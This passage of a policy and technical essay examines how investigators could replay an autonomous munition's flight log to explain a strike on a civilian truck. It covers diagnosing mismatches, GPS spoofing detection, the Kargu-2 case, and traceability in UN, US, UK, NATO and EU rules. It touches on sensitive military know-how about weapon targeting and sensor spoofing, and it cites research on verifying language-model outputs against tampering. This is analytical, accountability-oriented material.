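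A silent weapon also leaves its owner with little information about how it performed. In October, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, said that Russian online channels were offering money for videos of hits by Shahed attack drones. He thinks Russia wants the videos to analyse how well the drones' visual navigation works (Novyny.LIVE's *Флеш*). If he is right, Russia is paying for videos as a poor substitute for flight logs.

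## Running the replay and judging the result

After recovering and decrypting the munition's log, an army still has to check whether replaying it reproduces the flight. If every replayed value matches the log, the investigator can trace step by step how the munition chose the flatbed. If not, the first mismatch is her best clue to what is wrong with the record or her own equipment.

### From the recorder to the first mismatch

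She works in this order:

1. Copy the recorder's memory before anyone switches the weapon on, hash the copy, and give a duplicate to somebody outside the unit.
2. Check the hash chain against the hashes held elsewhere, and list every gap in the message numbers.
3. Load every file in the version manifest onto a spare flight computer of the same model, and compare the hashes.
4. Replay a reference flight, for which the manufacturer has supplied both the log and the correct results.
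5. Load the last checkpoint before the moment of interest, and cut the software off from live sensors and clocks.
6. Feed in the recorded messages in the order in which the munition processed them.
7. On each pass through the decision loop, compare the network outputs, tracks, random draws and actions with the log, and stop at the first mismatch.

Replaying the reference flight takes little time and can save weeks. If the spare computer fails to reproduce that flight, the fault is in the bench setup, not the accident record. The investigator should also write down what counts as a match before running the accident replay, because she may be tempted to relax the criteria once she sees which truck the replay attacks.

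Suppose the munition's loop runs 30 times a second and the software ignores any frame older than 40 milliseconds. The investigator loads a checkpoint from eight seconds before the choice, and the first 239 passes match. The table shows the last of those passes and the next one:

| Pass | Value | Log | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,639 | Scores, north and south | 0.81 and 0.74 | 0.81 and 0.74 |
| 35,640 | Hash of the newest frame | 5e0c… | 5e0c… |
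| 35,640 | Age of that frame | 38 ms | 41 ms |
| 35,640 | Scores used, north and south | 0.81 and 0.77 | 0.81 and 0.74 |
| 35,640 | Gap between the scores | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 35,640 | Random draw | 0.62 | None |
| 35,640 | Target | Southern truck | Northern truck |

The first mismatch is in the age of the frame, although the frame itself is the same, and it leads the replay to select a different target. The replay program took the time from the bench computer's clock instead of the log, so the software rejected the frame as stale and kept the southern truck's old score. The investigator enters the logged age of 38 milliseconds and runs the pass again. If every later value now matches, she has found the whole cause, but a new mismatch half a second later would mean there is a second cause.

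If the log didn't contain the frame's age, she could still infer that the frame was no more than 40 milliseconds old, because the software used the new score of 0.77 and so must have accepted the frame. She could reasonably continue the replay on that basis. But because she would be using a logged result to choose an input, the match at that step would no longer be evidence that the log is right, and she should say so in her findings.

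She should also replay the rest of the flight, starting each interval from its own checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 10 seconds, a 20-minute flight has 120 intervals, and an error in one doesn't affect the comparison in the next.

Ordinary drone logs don't allow such a comparison. Kim, Kim and colleagues explain in *From Control Model to Program* that these logs record the vehicle's high-level states and events but not how the control program ran, so a cause inside the program often stays hidden. Their tool, MAYDAY, records much more and traces an accident back to the part of the program that first went wrong. But when Choi and colleagues tried it on their delivery drone, every controller looked abnormal within 0.1 seconds of the fatal turn, and MAYDAY identified the position controller as the source when the cause was a bad setting in the velocity controller. Choi and colleagues were testing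 a competitor to their own tool, but the difficulty is real. Errors spread through a control loop so fast that a log with one entry per second can't show where they began.

### What a mismatch means

Each common cause of a mismatch leaves its own pattern:

| Cause | Typical pattern | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input | The replay matches until a gap in the message numbers | See whether the first mismatch directly follows the gap |
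| Wrong version | Mismatches start when the changed component first runs, and recur in other intervals | Compare all hashes with the manifest and replay the reference flight |
| Rounding | The network's input is identical but its scores differ in the last digits | Use the original engine file, batch size and chip model, and see whether the difference disappears |
| Unrecorded timing | Two replays of the same record may disagree with each other | Repeat the replay while loading the processor or delaying messages |
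| Altered data | One entry is wrong, and the entries after it match again | Check the hashes, and see which value the later entries follow from |

A memory error during the flight can look much like an alteration. Suppose the log gives the southern truck 0.77, but the replay gets 0.70 from the same frame. If a bit flipped in the munition's memory, the software used 0.77, so the gap was 0.04 and it made a random draw, which advanced its generator by one place. If somebody edited the score afterwards, the software used 0.70, so the gap was 0.11 and it made no draw. The later draws in the log show which of these happened, unless the forger changed them too. The forger would then have to invent a consistent history up to the end of the log, and replaying the recorded frames would still not produce that history.

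Even a perfectly matching replay can't reveal false position signals from an enemy, because the replayed software follows them to the same wrong place. RVPlayer can detect such deception by simulating the mission and comparing the outcome with the actual crash site. If the two disagree, it flags a possible false sensor signal and checks the sensors in turn, comparing the satellite position with the crash site, then the motion sensors with the satellite position, and so on. An investigator can do the same with the munition's log, using the crater as the true final position.

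Choi and colleagues can also estimate when the deception began. They calculate the gap $e$ between the satellite position and the position worked out from the motion sensors. This gap always drifts slowly. If an attacker adds a false offset that grows by $c$ metres per second from time $t_0$, the gap's rate of change jumps by $c$ at that moment. With $f$ samples per second, its second derivative therefore has a spike of about

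$$\ddot e(t_0) \approx c f$$

An offset that grows by 0.5 metres per second, sampled 10 times a second, produces an acceleration spike of 5 m/s², which stands out from the small error of a working motion sensor. In 23 spoofing attacks on drones and ground vehicles, RVPlayer identified the spoofed sensor every time and usually located the start of the attack to within about a second. It needs some accurate sensors, though. If both the satellite receiver and the motion sensors are wrong, it can't verify the others.

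### Proving beforehand that replay works

Sparrow and colleagues expect testers to need new instruments for judging autonomous decisions. Replay is one such instrument, and it needs calibration, so an army should run its first replay before it has an accident to investigate.

The simplest routine is to replay every test flight overnight and investigate every mismatch, including those that didn't change the action. A run of successes limits the failure rate less than people expect. If all of $n$ independent flights replay exactly, the true failure rate could, at 95% confidence, still be as high as about

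$$\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 successful replays, replay could still fail for 3% of flights, and the army needs 300 successes to lower that figure to 1%. These figures apply only to flights like the ones tested, so the test set should include flights with jamming, many vehicles in view, a hot processor and a restart in mid-air.

Testers also have to make the replay fail on purpose. One person deletes a message, swaps two messages, installs a rebuilt engine file, changes a digit in a random draw, or cuts the power while the recorder is writing. A colleague who doesn't know what was changed then has to find the first mismatch and identify its cause. The army should record how many faults the team detected and how many it diagnosed correctly, because a team that detects every fault but attributes them all to rounding isn't ready to investigate a strike.

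One of these tests should check the comparison program. If a programming error makes it compare the log with a copy of the log, every flight will appear to match. Changing one logged score and leaving the inputs alone would expose the error.

### Matching within a tolerance

Some replays can't be exact, for example because the last flight computer of the right model has failed. The investigator can then run the network on a different chip and accept small differences in the scores. She has to choose the tolerance with the decision in mind. At the junction, the gap between the trucks was 0.04 and the random rule applied up to 0.05. If each score may be off by $\varepsilon$, the gap may be off by $2\varepsilon$, so the replay reproduces the original decision reliably only if

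$$2\varepsilon < 0.05 - 0.04, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \varepsilon < 0.005$$

A tolerance of 0.02 may sound strict, but it would accept scores that send the munition to either truck.

The best recent evidence on such matching comes from language models. In the seeded comparison described earlier, Karvonen and colleagues averaged each token's distance from the trusted copy's own choice over a batch of tokens, and tested whether the average could separate sound outputs from faulty ones. The table gives their results for the hardest of three models. Each figure is the chance that the test finds a randomly chosen faulty batch more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing:

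| Fault | 1 token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored intermediate values cut to 8 bits | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Randomness setting of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The last row shows how too wide a tolerance can hide a fault. Karvonen and colleagues built their baseline for sound outputs from two types of GPU, and the differences between the GPUs were large enough to mask the changed setting. When they allowed only 1% false alarms, the test did no better than chance on this fault, even with 10,000 tokens. With the same GPU and software on both sides, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. They also left one popular software package out of the main baseline for this model, because its ordinary deviations were as large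 as those from cutting the stored values to 8 bits, and a tolerance wide enough to accept the package would have accepted that fault too.

An average can also hide a rare error. In another test, the software ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens and picked one of the two leading candidates at random. The average distance did not reveal this in the hardest model, but a statistic that counted only the most extreme distances detected it with 10,000 tokens. A weapon's target choice is a similarly rare event, and an average over the whole flight would hide an error in it, so the investigator should look at the largest differences first.

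The share of matching actions can be even more misleading. With the wrong seed, between 76% and 85% of tokens still matched, depending on the model, because one candidate was often so far ahead that the random numbers made no difference. The munition's log will also contain many decisions in which one option is far ahead. An investigator who reports that 85% of the actions matched may have replayed the flight with the wrong seed, so she should count the close decisions separately.

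Karvonen and colleagues' second method could improve the munition's log. It takes a fingerprint of the network's internal values that, unlike a hash, shows how large a difference is. The method multiplies thousands of these values by a fixed random table to get a few numbers, so similar values give similar numbers. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost without error. For the munition, 32 such numbers per frame at 4 bytes each would add about 4.6 megabytes to a 20-minute log. They would let the investigator tell a rounding difference from a wrong network, even on a different chip. But a fingerprint confirms only that the network processed the frame, not that the software then acted on the scores.

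### Counting how often the action recurs

The investigator can also run the choice many times, adding small random errors to the scores, and count how often the munition attacks the southern truck. Karvonen and colleagues describe this method for software whose choices are too complicated to analyse directly, and suggest about 1,000 runs. The size of the errors should come from test flights that the army has replayed on the same substitute chip.

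For the junction, she can calculate the answer. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the draw stays at 0.62, the southern truck wins whenever the gap is 0.05 or less:

$$P(\text{south}) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.05 - 0.04}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.004$, the recorded action recurs in 96% of runs. With $\sigma = 0.02$, it recurs in only 64%, and selecting either truck would look believable. If the draw were also missing from the log, these figures would fall to about 48% and 32%.

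The same method works for timing. She can vary each message's delay within the range measured in tests and check whether the last frame usually arrives before the choice.

A recurrence of 96% means that small errors rarely change the action, given everything else in the record, not that the log is 96% likely to be genuine. If the recorded action recurs in only 2 runs out of 1,000, the munition may have done something unlikely, but the investigator should first look for a missing input or an altered entry.

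### What-if runs and where the recording ends

Once the unchanged replay works, the investigator can change one thing at a time. In RVPlayer's delivery-drone case, an attacker had raised a control setting from 0.6 to 5.7 several days before the crash. Choi and colleagues found that the simulated drone survived the sharp turn when they undid that change, and also when they kept the bad setting but removed the wind. It still crashed when they removed an unrelated change. So the crash needed both the bad setting and the wind.

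Real logs contain many possible causes of an accident, so RVPlayer searches for the smallest set of changes that prevents it without disturbing the rest of the mission. In 18 test cases, it found the right cause each time, after 74 to 178 replays and at most about two and a half hours. In a comparison with MAYDAY and another tool, it identified all 68 attacks. These results are strong, but the developers used known types of attack from earlier research, ran many of them in simulation and assumed that the control software itself was trustworthy.

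They also checked their what-if runs against real flights, which few others have done. They flew a drone around a square course while changing three settings, then replayed that flight in simulation with different combinations of the changes removed. On the same day, they flew the real drone five times with each combination. The simulated paths stayed close to the real ones, though the course was simple and the wind was light.

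The smallest change that would have prevented an accident doesn't necessarily show what was to blame. At the junction, a draw of 0.31 would have saved the driver, as would a margin of 0.03 or a network that recognised pipes. A search program would rank these changes by whatever measure of size its designers gave it. Changing the draw is the smallest change, but it is the least useful finding because nobody can be expected to prevent an unlucky draw.

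What-if runs on recorded data are reliable only until the vehicle does something it didn't do in the recording. Applied Intuition's *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* (2021) describes how developers of self-driving cars test perception on the original sensor data, because recognising an object doesn't move the car. They test planning and control in simulation, because the car may brake or turn where the real one didn't.

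The investigator can run a newer recognition network on the frames recorded up to the munition's choice of target and see which truck it would have selected. But she can't use those frames to find out what would have happened if the operator had never widened the search area, because the munition would have spent the next 17 minutes searching other roads.

RVPlayer avoids this limit for motion because it records the wind's effect separately, so a simulator can apply it to a different flight path. Separating a street scene from the camera's view of it is harder. A simulator has to make up whatever the camera didn't capture, including any people behind the northern truck.

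The army should therefore test the simulator on the real flight first. If the network scores the flatbed at 0.77 in the camera footage but 0.70 in the simulator's rendering of the same junction, the simulator isn't accurate enough for a question that depends on a difference of 0.01. A report should also mark where each what-if run departs from the recording, so that readers don't mistake simulated events for recorded ones.

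### What a faithful replay leaves unexplained

If the replay matches at every step, the investigator can identify which frames, messages and random draw led to the strike, and rule out several other explanations, such as a different software version or a corrupted score. A closer match also makes it clearer that nothing malfunctioned and the munition followed its programming. The inquiry then has to move on to the people who wrote, approved and used the software.

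She can use the replay to start investigating why the network gave the flatbed 0.77. She can cover the pipes in the frame with grey and run the network again. If the score falls to 0.30, the pipes affected the score. She would still need the training images to find out why the network had learned to treat pipes as launch tubes.

Running the software cannot show whether a random choice between two vehicles was acceptable, or whether the operator knew that civilian lorries used the junction.

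### Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government drove troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar back from Tripoli. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross, includes the key passage from the UN experts' report, *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). According to the experts, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating soldiers, and the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

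Many commentators asked whether this was the first time an autonomous weapon had killed someone, but the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. The word "or" makes it unclear which weapon made which attack. A weapon programmed to attack without a link may still have had a link and an operator. The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, can steer itself by machine vision, but a person can also fly it. The experts reported significant casualties among Haftar's forces but didn't explicitly say that a Kargu-2 had killed anybody on its own.

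Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor, calls the debate misguided in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). He thinks it matters more whether the drones could tell fighters from civilians and spare people who were wounded or surrendering. Testers could partly answer that without a flight log by running the same software version on pictures of men who have dropped their rifles. They would need a drone's camera frames to learn whether it encountered such a man in Libya and attacked him anyway.

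No log from these attacks is public. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia at least had wreckage with readable code. Code from a Kargu-2, however, would show only that the drone could choose targets, which nobody disputes. A log entry of about 20 bytes per attack, recording the time, mode and link status, could have shown whether a person or the software was in control, if outsiders had reason to trust it.

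## What military and civilian rules require

No international rule required the forces in Libya to log whether a person or the software had chosen a target, and none requires it today. Governments have written principles, directives and draft treaty clauses on military AI, and several of these documents use the word "traceable". The word may refer to a record of what the system did, an explanation of why it did so, or the ability to run the decision again, and a weapon can provide one of these without the others.

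The table compares the main texts. A dash means that the text sets no rule.

| Text | Who must record or document what | Kept for | Who may see it | Binding? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN draft, December 2025 | States must be able to investigate and report incidents | – | Left to each state | No | Investigation, without specifying a record |
| UN experts' report, September 2026 | No traceability duty | – | – | No | Understanding before use |
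| US AI principle "traceable", 2020 | Pentagon: methods, data sources, design documents | General records rules | Relevant personnel | As internal policy | Records and understanding |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Pentagon: technologies and data that people can audit | General records rules | Relevant personnel | As internal policy, with waivers | Records and explanation |
| US reporting laws | Pentagon: policy changes, waivers, approvals, deployments | – | Committees of Congress | Yes | Records of policy, not of engagements |
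| UK JSP 936, 2024 | Defence teams: evidence that an AI system is dependable | General records rules | Ministry of Defence | As internal policy | Records and understanding |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Members: review methods, sources and procedures | – | NATO or national reviewers | No | Records and explanation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers: automatic event logs, which users must keep too | At least six months | Authorities, on request | Yes, from 2027 or 2028, but not for military systems | Records, sometimes explanation |
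| ISO/IEC 24970 | Whoever adopts it: events in an AI system | – | – | Only if a law or contract refers to it | Records |

None of these texts asks for replay.

### Traceability in the UN drafts

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and incendiaries. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on elements of a possible new instrument. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised a shared draft known as the rolling text.

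The November 2024 draft of the rolling text included traceability. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, a campaign group's briefing for the March 2025 session, lists it with predictability, reliability and explainability among the elements needed for meaningful human control. The 18 December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses none of these four words. It says instead that states must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may have violated international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict).

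The December draft would also limit where and how long a weapon may operate and which types of target it may be used against, and would bar it from significantly changing its mission parameters on its own. An investigator could check much of this from a short log of settings, times and positions. The draft doesn't require such a log, so a state could accept the duty to investigate and still field weapons that leave no records to examine.

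The four words reappeared in 2026, when paragraph 39(c) of a draft report dated 7 July contained all of them. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep that paragraph. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the draft report along with a new rolling text of 5 June.

### What the delegates disagreed about

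Pakistan made the fullest case for keeping the words, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript. It argued that a commander can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if they are predictable, and that this judgement means little unless the weapon behaves consistently. It also argued that nobody can investigate effectively afterwards or hold an individual accountable unless the designers have built in traceability and explainability.

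The last step is too strong. GAO explained the Patriot failure at Dhahran without any recording from the battery, and a court can judge a commander for sending a weapon into a crowded street without knowing how its network scored each person there. But investigators who have no record often can't tell a bad order from a software fault, and different people would be responsible for each.

Türkiye wanted softer wording on individual accountability because it thought it was unsettled who bears criminal responsibility when a weapon selects and engages a target without human intervention. The Chair answered that this difficulty was why the draft included terms such as traceability.

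Russia said it did not understand what the disputed words meant or how anyone would apply them in practice, though it offered to help define them. The United Arab Emirates also pointed to the lack of agreed definitions. Türkiye objected that the Chair had removed "adequately" before "predictable", because nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for a learning system. The United States said humanitarian law contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon, and wanted to tie any such text to existing rules on attacks.

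A requirement for deterministic replay would avoid several of these objections because replay has an exact definition and doesn't depend on forecasting. An investigator can reproduce the draw of 0.62 at the junction even though nobody could have predicted it. A replay rule would allow the random choice between the trucks as long as the munition logged it, whereas a rule requiring every action to be predictable would ban that choice. The American objection would remain, because humanitarian law doesn't require a decision to be repeatable either.

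Delegates also argued about the duty to investigate. Russia wanted to delete the clause as interference in states' internal affairs. The United States called investigation good practice rather than an existing obligation, and proposed "should" instead of "must". Pakistan replied that the clause leaves each state free to design its own mechanism, and that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations.

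### The final report

The Chair's revised draft of 3 September kept the disputed terms. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he told delegates that he had added wording to clarify the terms and had reduced the investigation paragraph to its essence. Switzerland called the text a minimum and warned against further deletions.

American and Russian delegates then made numerous changes over about 15 hours, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's summary of a Washington Post investigation. Each delegation brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as the others, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays the same investigation, reports that the deletions included a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI.

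The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch says the final version removes references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organization does not list the investigation clause among the deletions. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Chair said at a meeting later that month that the report's risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. An army could meet that requirement with thorough trials and a good manual, even if the weapon has no recorder.

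The report's description of an autonomous weapon also affects which records matter. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it as a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without a human operator's intervention. In another United Nations transcript, the Chair explains that a system fits the description because of what it can do, whatever its purpose or primary function. A drone with an autonomous mode could therefore count even while somebody is steering it, and outsiders would need a log of the mode and link status to tell whether somebody was steering it on a given flight.

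The Chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that the planners have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, from a category from which the system chooses targets. "Rocket launchers" is a category, so the munition fits the description. If its order had named one battery that scouts had been watching, the army could argue that the munition doesn't fit. Checking this requires the order as the operator entered it.

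In the EJIL: Talk! analysis, Aurel Sari sees another problem in networks of sensors and weapons. The sensor that finds a target and the computer that confirms it may change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to say in advance which components make up the weapon. A recorder on the munition alone would then miss part of the decision. Every component that might contribute would need its own log, with synchronized clocks.

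### The mandate of November 2026

The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November without launching treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", which was replaced by "elaborate" early on the last day. A reference to prohibitions and restrictions was also removed. According to A News, a group of experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

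Austria had argued that countries need legal clarity because differing national interpretations could undermine international law, and that another round of discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing. The ICRC wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. Russia says existing humanitarian law already applies in full, so it sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war, and wants each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States had said in September that parts of the expert group's draft misstated the law or went beyond the group's mandate. Türkiye opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument.

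According to Human Rights Watch, 70 parties to the convention, a majority, favour negotiations, but decisions require consensus. Løvold, who supports a treaty, concludes that states will have to pursue one elsewhere. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, insists that a binding instrument is still possible.

The new group could consider a recording duty whether or not its instrument becomes binding. Türkiye has said that nothing in the September report should require states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. A replay needs neither source code nor training data, because it runs the compiled program with the trained weights. An army would probably regard the program and weights as proprietary, but it could run the replay on its own premises while an inspector checks the hashes and watches the result.

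### American, British and NATO policy

"Traceable" is one of five principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. It means that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, and that others should be able to audit the methods, data sources and design documents. The principle mostly concerns development, so a weapon with excellent design documents but no recorder could comply.

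Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, took its current form in January 2023. It calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Auditable data sources could well include flight logs, but the directive doesn't specify what a log should contain.

Other parts of the directive are easier to check from a log. A weapon should complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, according to the annotated copy by the think tank CNAS (2023). If it can't, it has to break off or get further input from the operator. The area limit was new in 2023. Investigators could tell from a record of positions, times and messages whether the munition met these requirements, without re-running its network. CNAS also notes that an earlier requirement to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated became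 a weaker one to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, to be ready within 90 days, but the Pentagon had not published one by late September, according to UNIAN. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon has to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and give its reasons. It also has to notify Congress of waivers and report each year, until the end of 2029, on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The directive itself creates no such legal duties to report outside the Pentagon. Congress would learn from these notices and reports that the army had fielded the munition, but not why it hit the flatbed.

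A Pentagon software instruction of September 2026 comes closer to what an investigator needs. It requires records of AI models, versions and datasets, which would supply much of the version manifest. The investigator would still need the weapon's inputs, internal state and random draws.

Britain's JSP 936, a November 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, makes senior officers answerable for responsible AI and calls for documented evidence from teams throughout a system's life. NATO's 2021 AI principles pair traceability with explainability, and members are to achieve both partly through review methods and procedures. The principles are a political commitment rather than a treaty obligation.

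Armed forces wrote these policies mainly for themselves. The driver's family would find it hard to obtain the munition's log under any of them.

### The EU AI Act and logging standards

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most specific duties in the table. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Authorities can demand the provider's logs if they give reasons. The provider must also keep technical documentation available for ten years after the system goes on the market.

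Article 12 is precise about content in only one case, the remote identification of people by their faces or other features. The log must then include:

- when each use began and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

This list has the same weakness as a recorder that saves only what the software detected. Investigators can examine the image if the system wrongly matches a passer-by, but the Act doesn't require anyone to keep the image if the system misses the person being sought. Saving the matched images also doesn't guarantee a replay, because a provider could meet the logging duty with software whose scores change slightly from run to run.

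The Act also entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role in some decisions that significantly affect them. After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An army could usefully adopt the same rule for recovered munitions.

None of this applies yet. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU gave final approval on 29 June to a package of changes to the Act. The package moved the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses, such as some police systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

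Once the duties apply, they will not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on use, so a recognition system that an army passes to the police could come under the Act. Most civilian machines that resemble the munition are also outside Article 12. Self-driving cars and certified drones follow the EU's vehicle and aviation laws, which have their own recorder rules. The AI Act only requires the EU to take the Act's requirements into account when writing further rules under those laws.

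ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have been working on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging that covers the capabilities a logging system needs and a common way of describing events. A shared format would let investigators read logs from different manufacturers with the same tools. But a log in that format could still lack the data needed to replay a decision, because an entry such as "Target selected, score 0.77" can be valid even if the frame that produced the score is gone.

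### What a munition with ordinary logs would satisfy

Suppose the army gives the munition an ordinary log that records the mission order, the software version, the operator's messages, the munition's positions, the network's scores and the chosen target, all with times. The log omits exact camera frames, checkpoints and random draws, and nobody has tested whether the software repeats its results.

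With adequate design documents and trials, this munition could meet the requirements for records in the American, British and NATO texts. Its records would also give a state enough information to open the kind of investigation the December 2025 draft describes. If the AI Act covered weapons, the log would probably meet Article 12. The munition might fail a strict explainability requirement, and adding replay wouldn't help, because re-running a neural network doesn't explain its decisions.

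An ordinary log can do a lot for accountability because it shows who widened the search area, whether the munition stayed inside it, and whether an order to break off arrived in time. These are the facts that matter most when an inquiry examines the conduct of commanders and operators.

It does less to hold the manufacturer to account. If the company claims that a damaged camera caused the score of 0.77, the investigator has no frame to test the claim against. She also can't tell whether the fault would recur in every other munition of that type. She could answer the second question in an afternoon if she had the exact frame and a spare flight computer. The company usually decides what its software logs, so a rule that requires only "logs" lets it choose much of the evidence about its own product.

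These rules therefore secure accountability only partly. An army that follows them can usually find out who gave an order, if the log survives. It may not be able to find out why the software carried out the order badly, and none of the military texts guarantees that anyone outside government will see the findings.

### Whether a rule should ask for replay

There are good reasons not to require replay. It costs money, because somebody has to store exact inputs and keep old software and working flight computers for decades, and it may also require slower arithmetic. It creates a record that an enemy would want to capture. A loitering munition normally destroys its recorder, so a strict rule would either ban such weapons or exempt the ones that most need investigating. If a rule didn't specify which software the replay has to cover, a manufacturer could evade it by re-running only the final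 comparison of 0.81 and 0.77.

Storage cost is the weakest of these objections. At 13 gigabytes per flight, an army that recovered the full record of 1,000 flights a month would collect 78 terabytes in six months, which fits on a handful of hard drives. Keeping spare computers and retesting software costs more, but the army has to do some of that for maintenance anyway.

Encryption and restricted access can keep a record secret, so secrecy is not usually a reason to avoid making one, though some weapons may be too sensitive for even a protected record.

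The objection about expendable weapons is harder to answer, but it applies to the recorder rather than the software. Before a munition is fielded, testers can check whether its decisions repeat, without adding any weight on board. This check also makes a small surviving record, such as the two transmitted image crops, much more useful.

The CCW is probably the wrong place for such detail. States that removed the word "traceability" in September are unlikely to agree on batch sizes, and a detailed clause could give opponents another reason to block the whole text. A government can put the requirement into its own directives and contracts without anyone's consent. For the munition, a contract might include these conditions:

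1. The replay covers everything from the camera frame to the choice of target.
2. The manufacturer records 300 varied test flights and reproduces every logged decision exactly on a second computer of the same model.
3. The army receives the compiled software, the engine file and several spare flight computers.
4. The munition transmits a decision record before it commits to an attack, unless the commander has ordered radio silence.
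5. The manufacturer repeats the replays after every software change, and reports any decision that comes out differently.

The fifth condition would also help with legal reviews. Under the December 2025 draft, states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The United Arab Emirates supported that threshold because states would not have to review every minor change. Reviewers can apply the threshold by replaying old flights. An update that only rebuilds the engine file may seem minor, but if the new version chooses the other truck in three of the 300 flights, the lawyers should look at it again.
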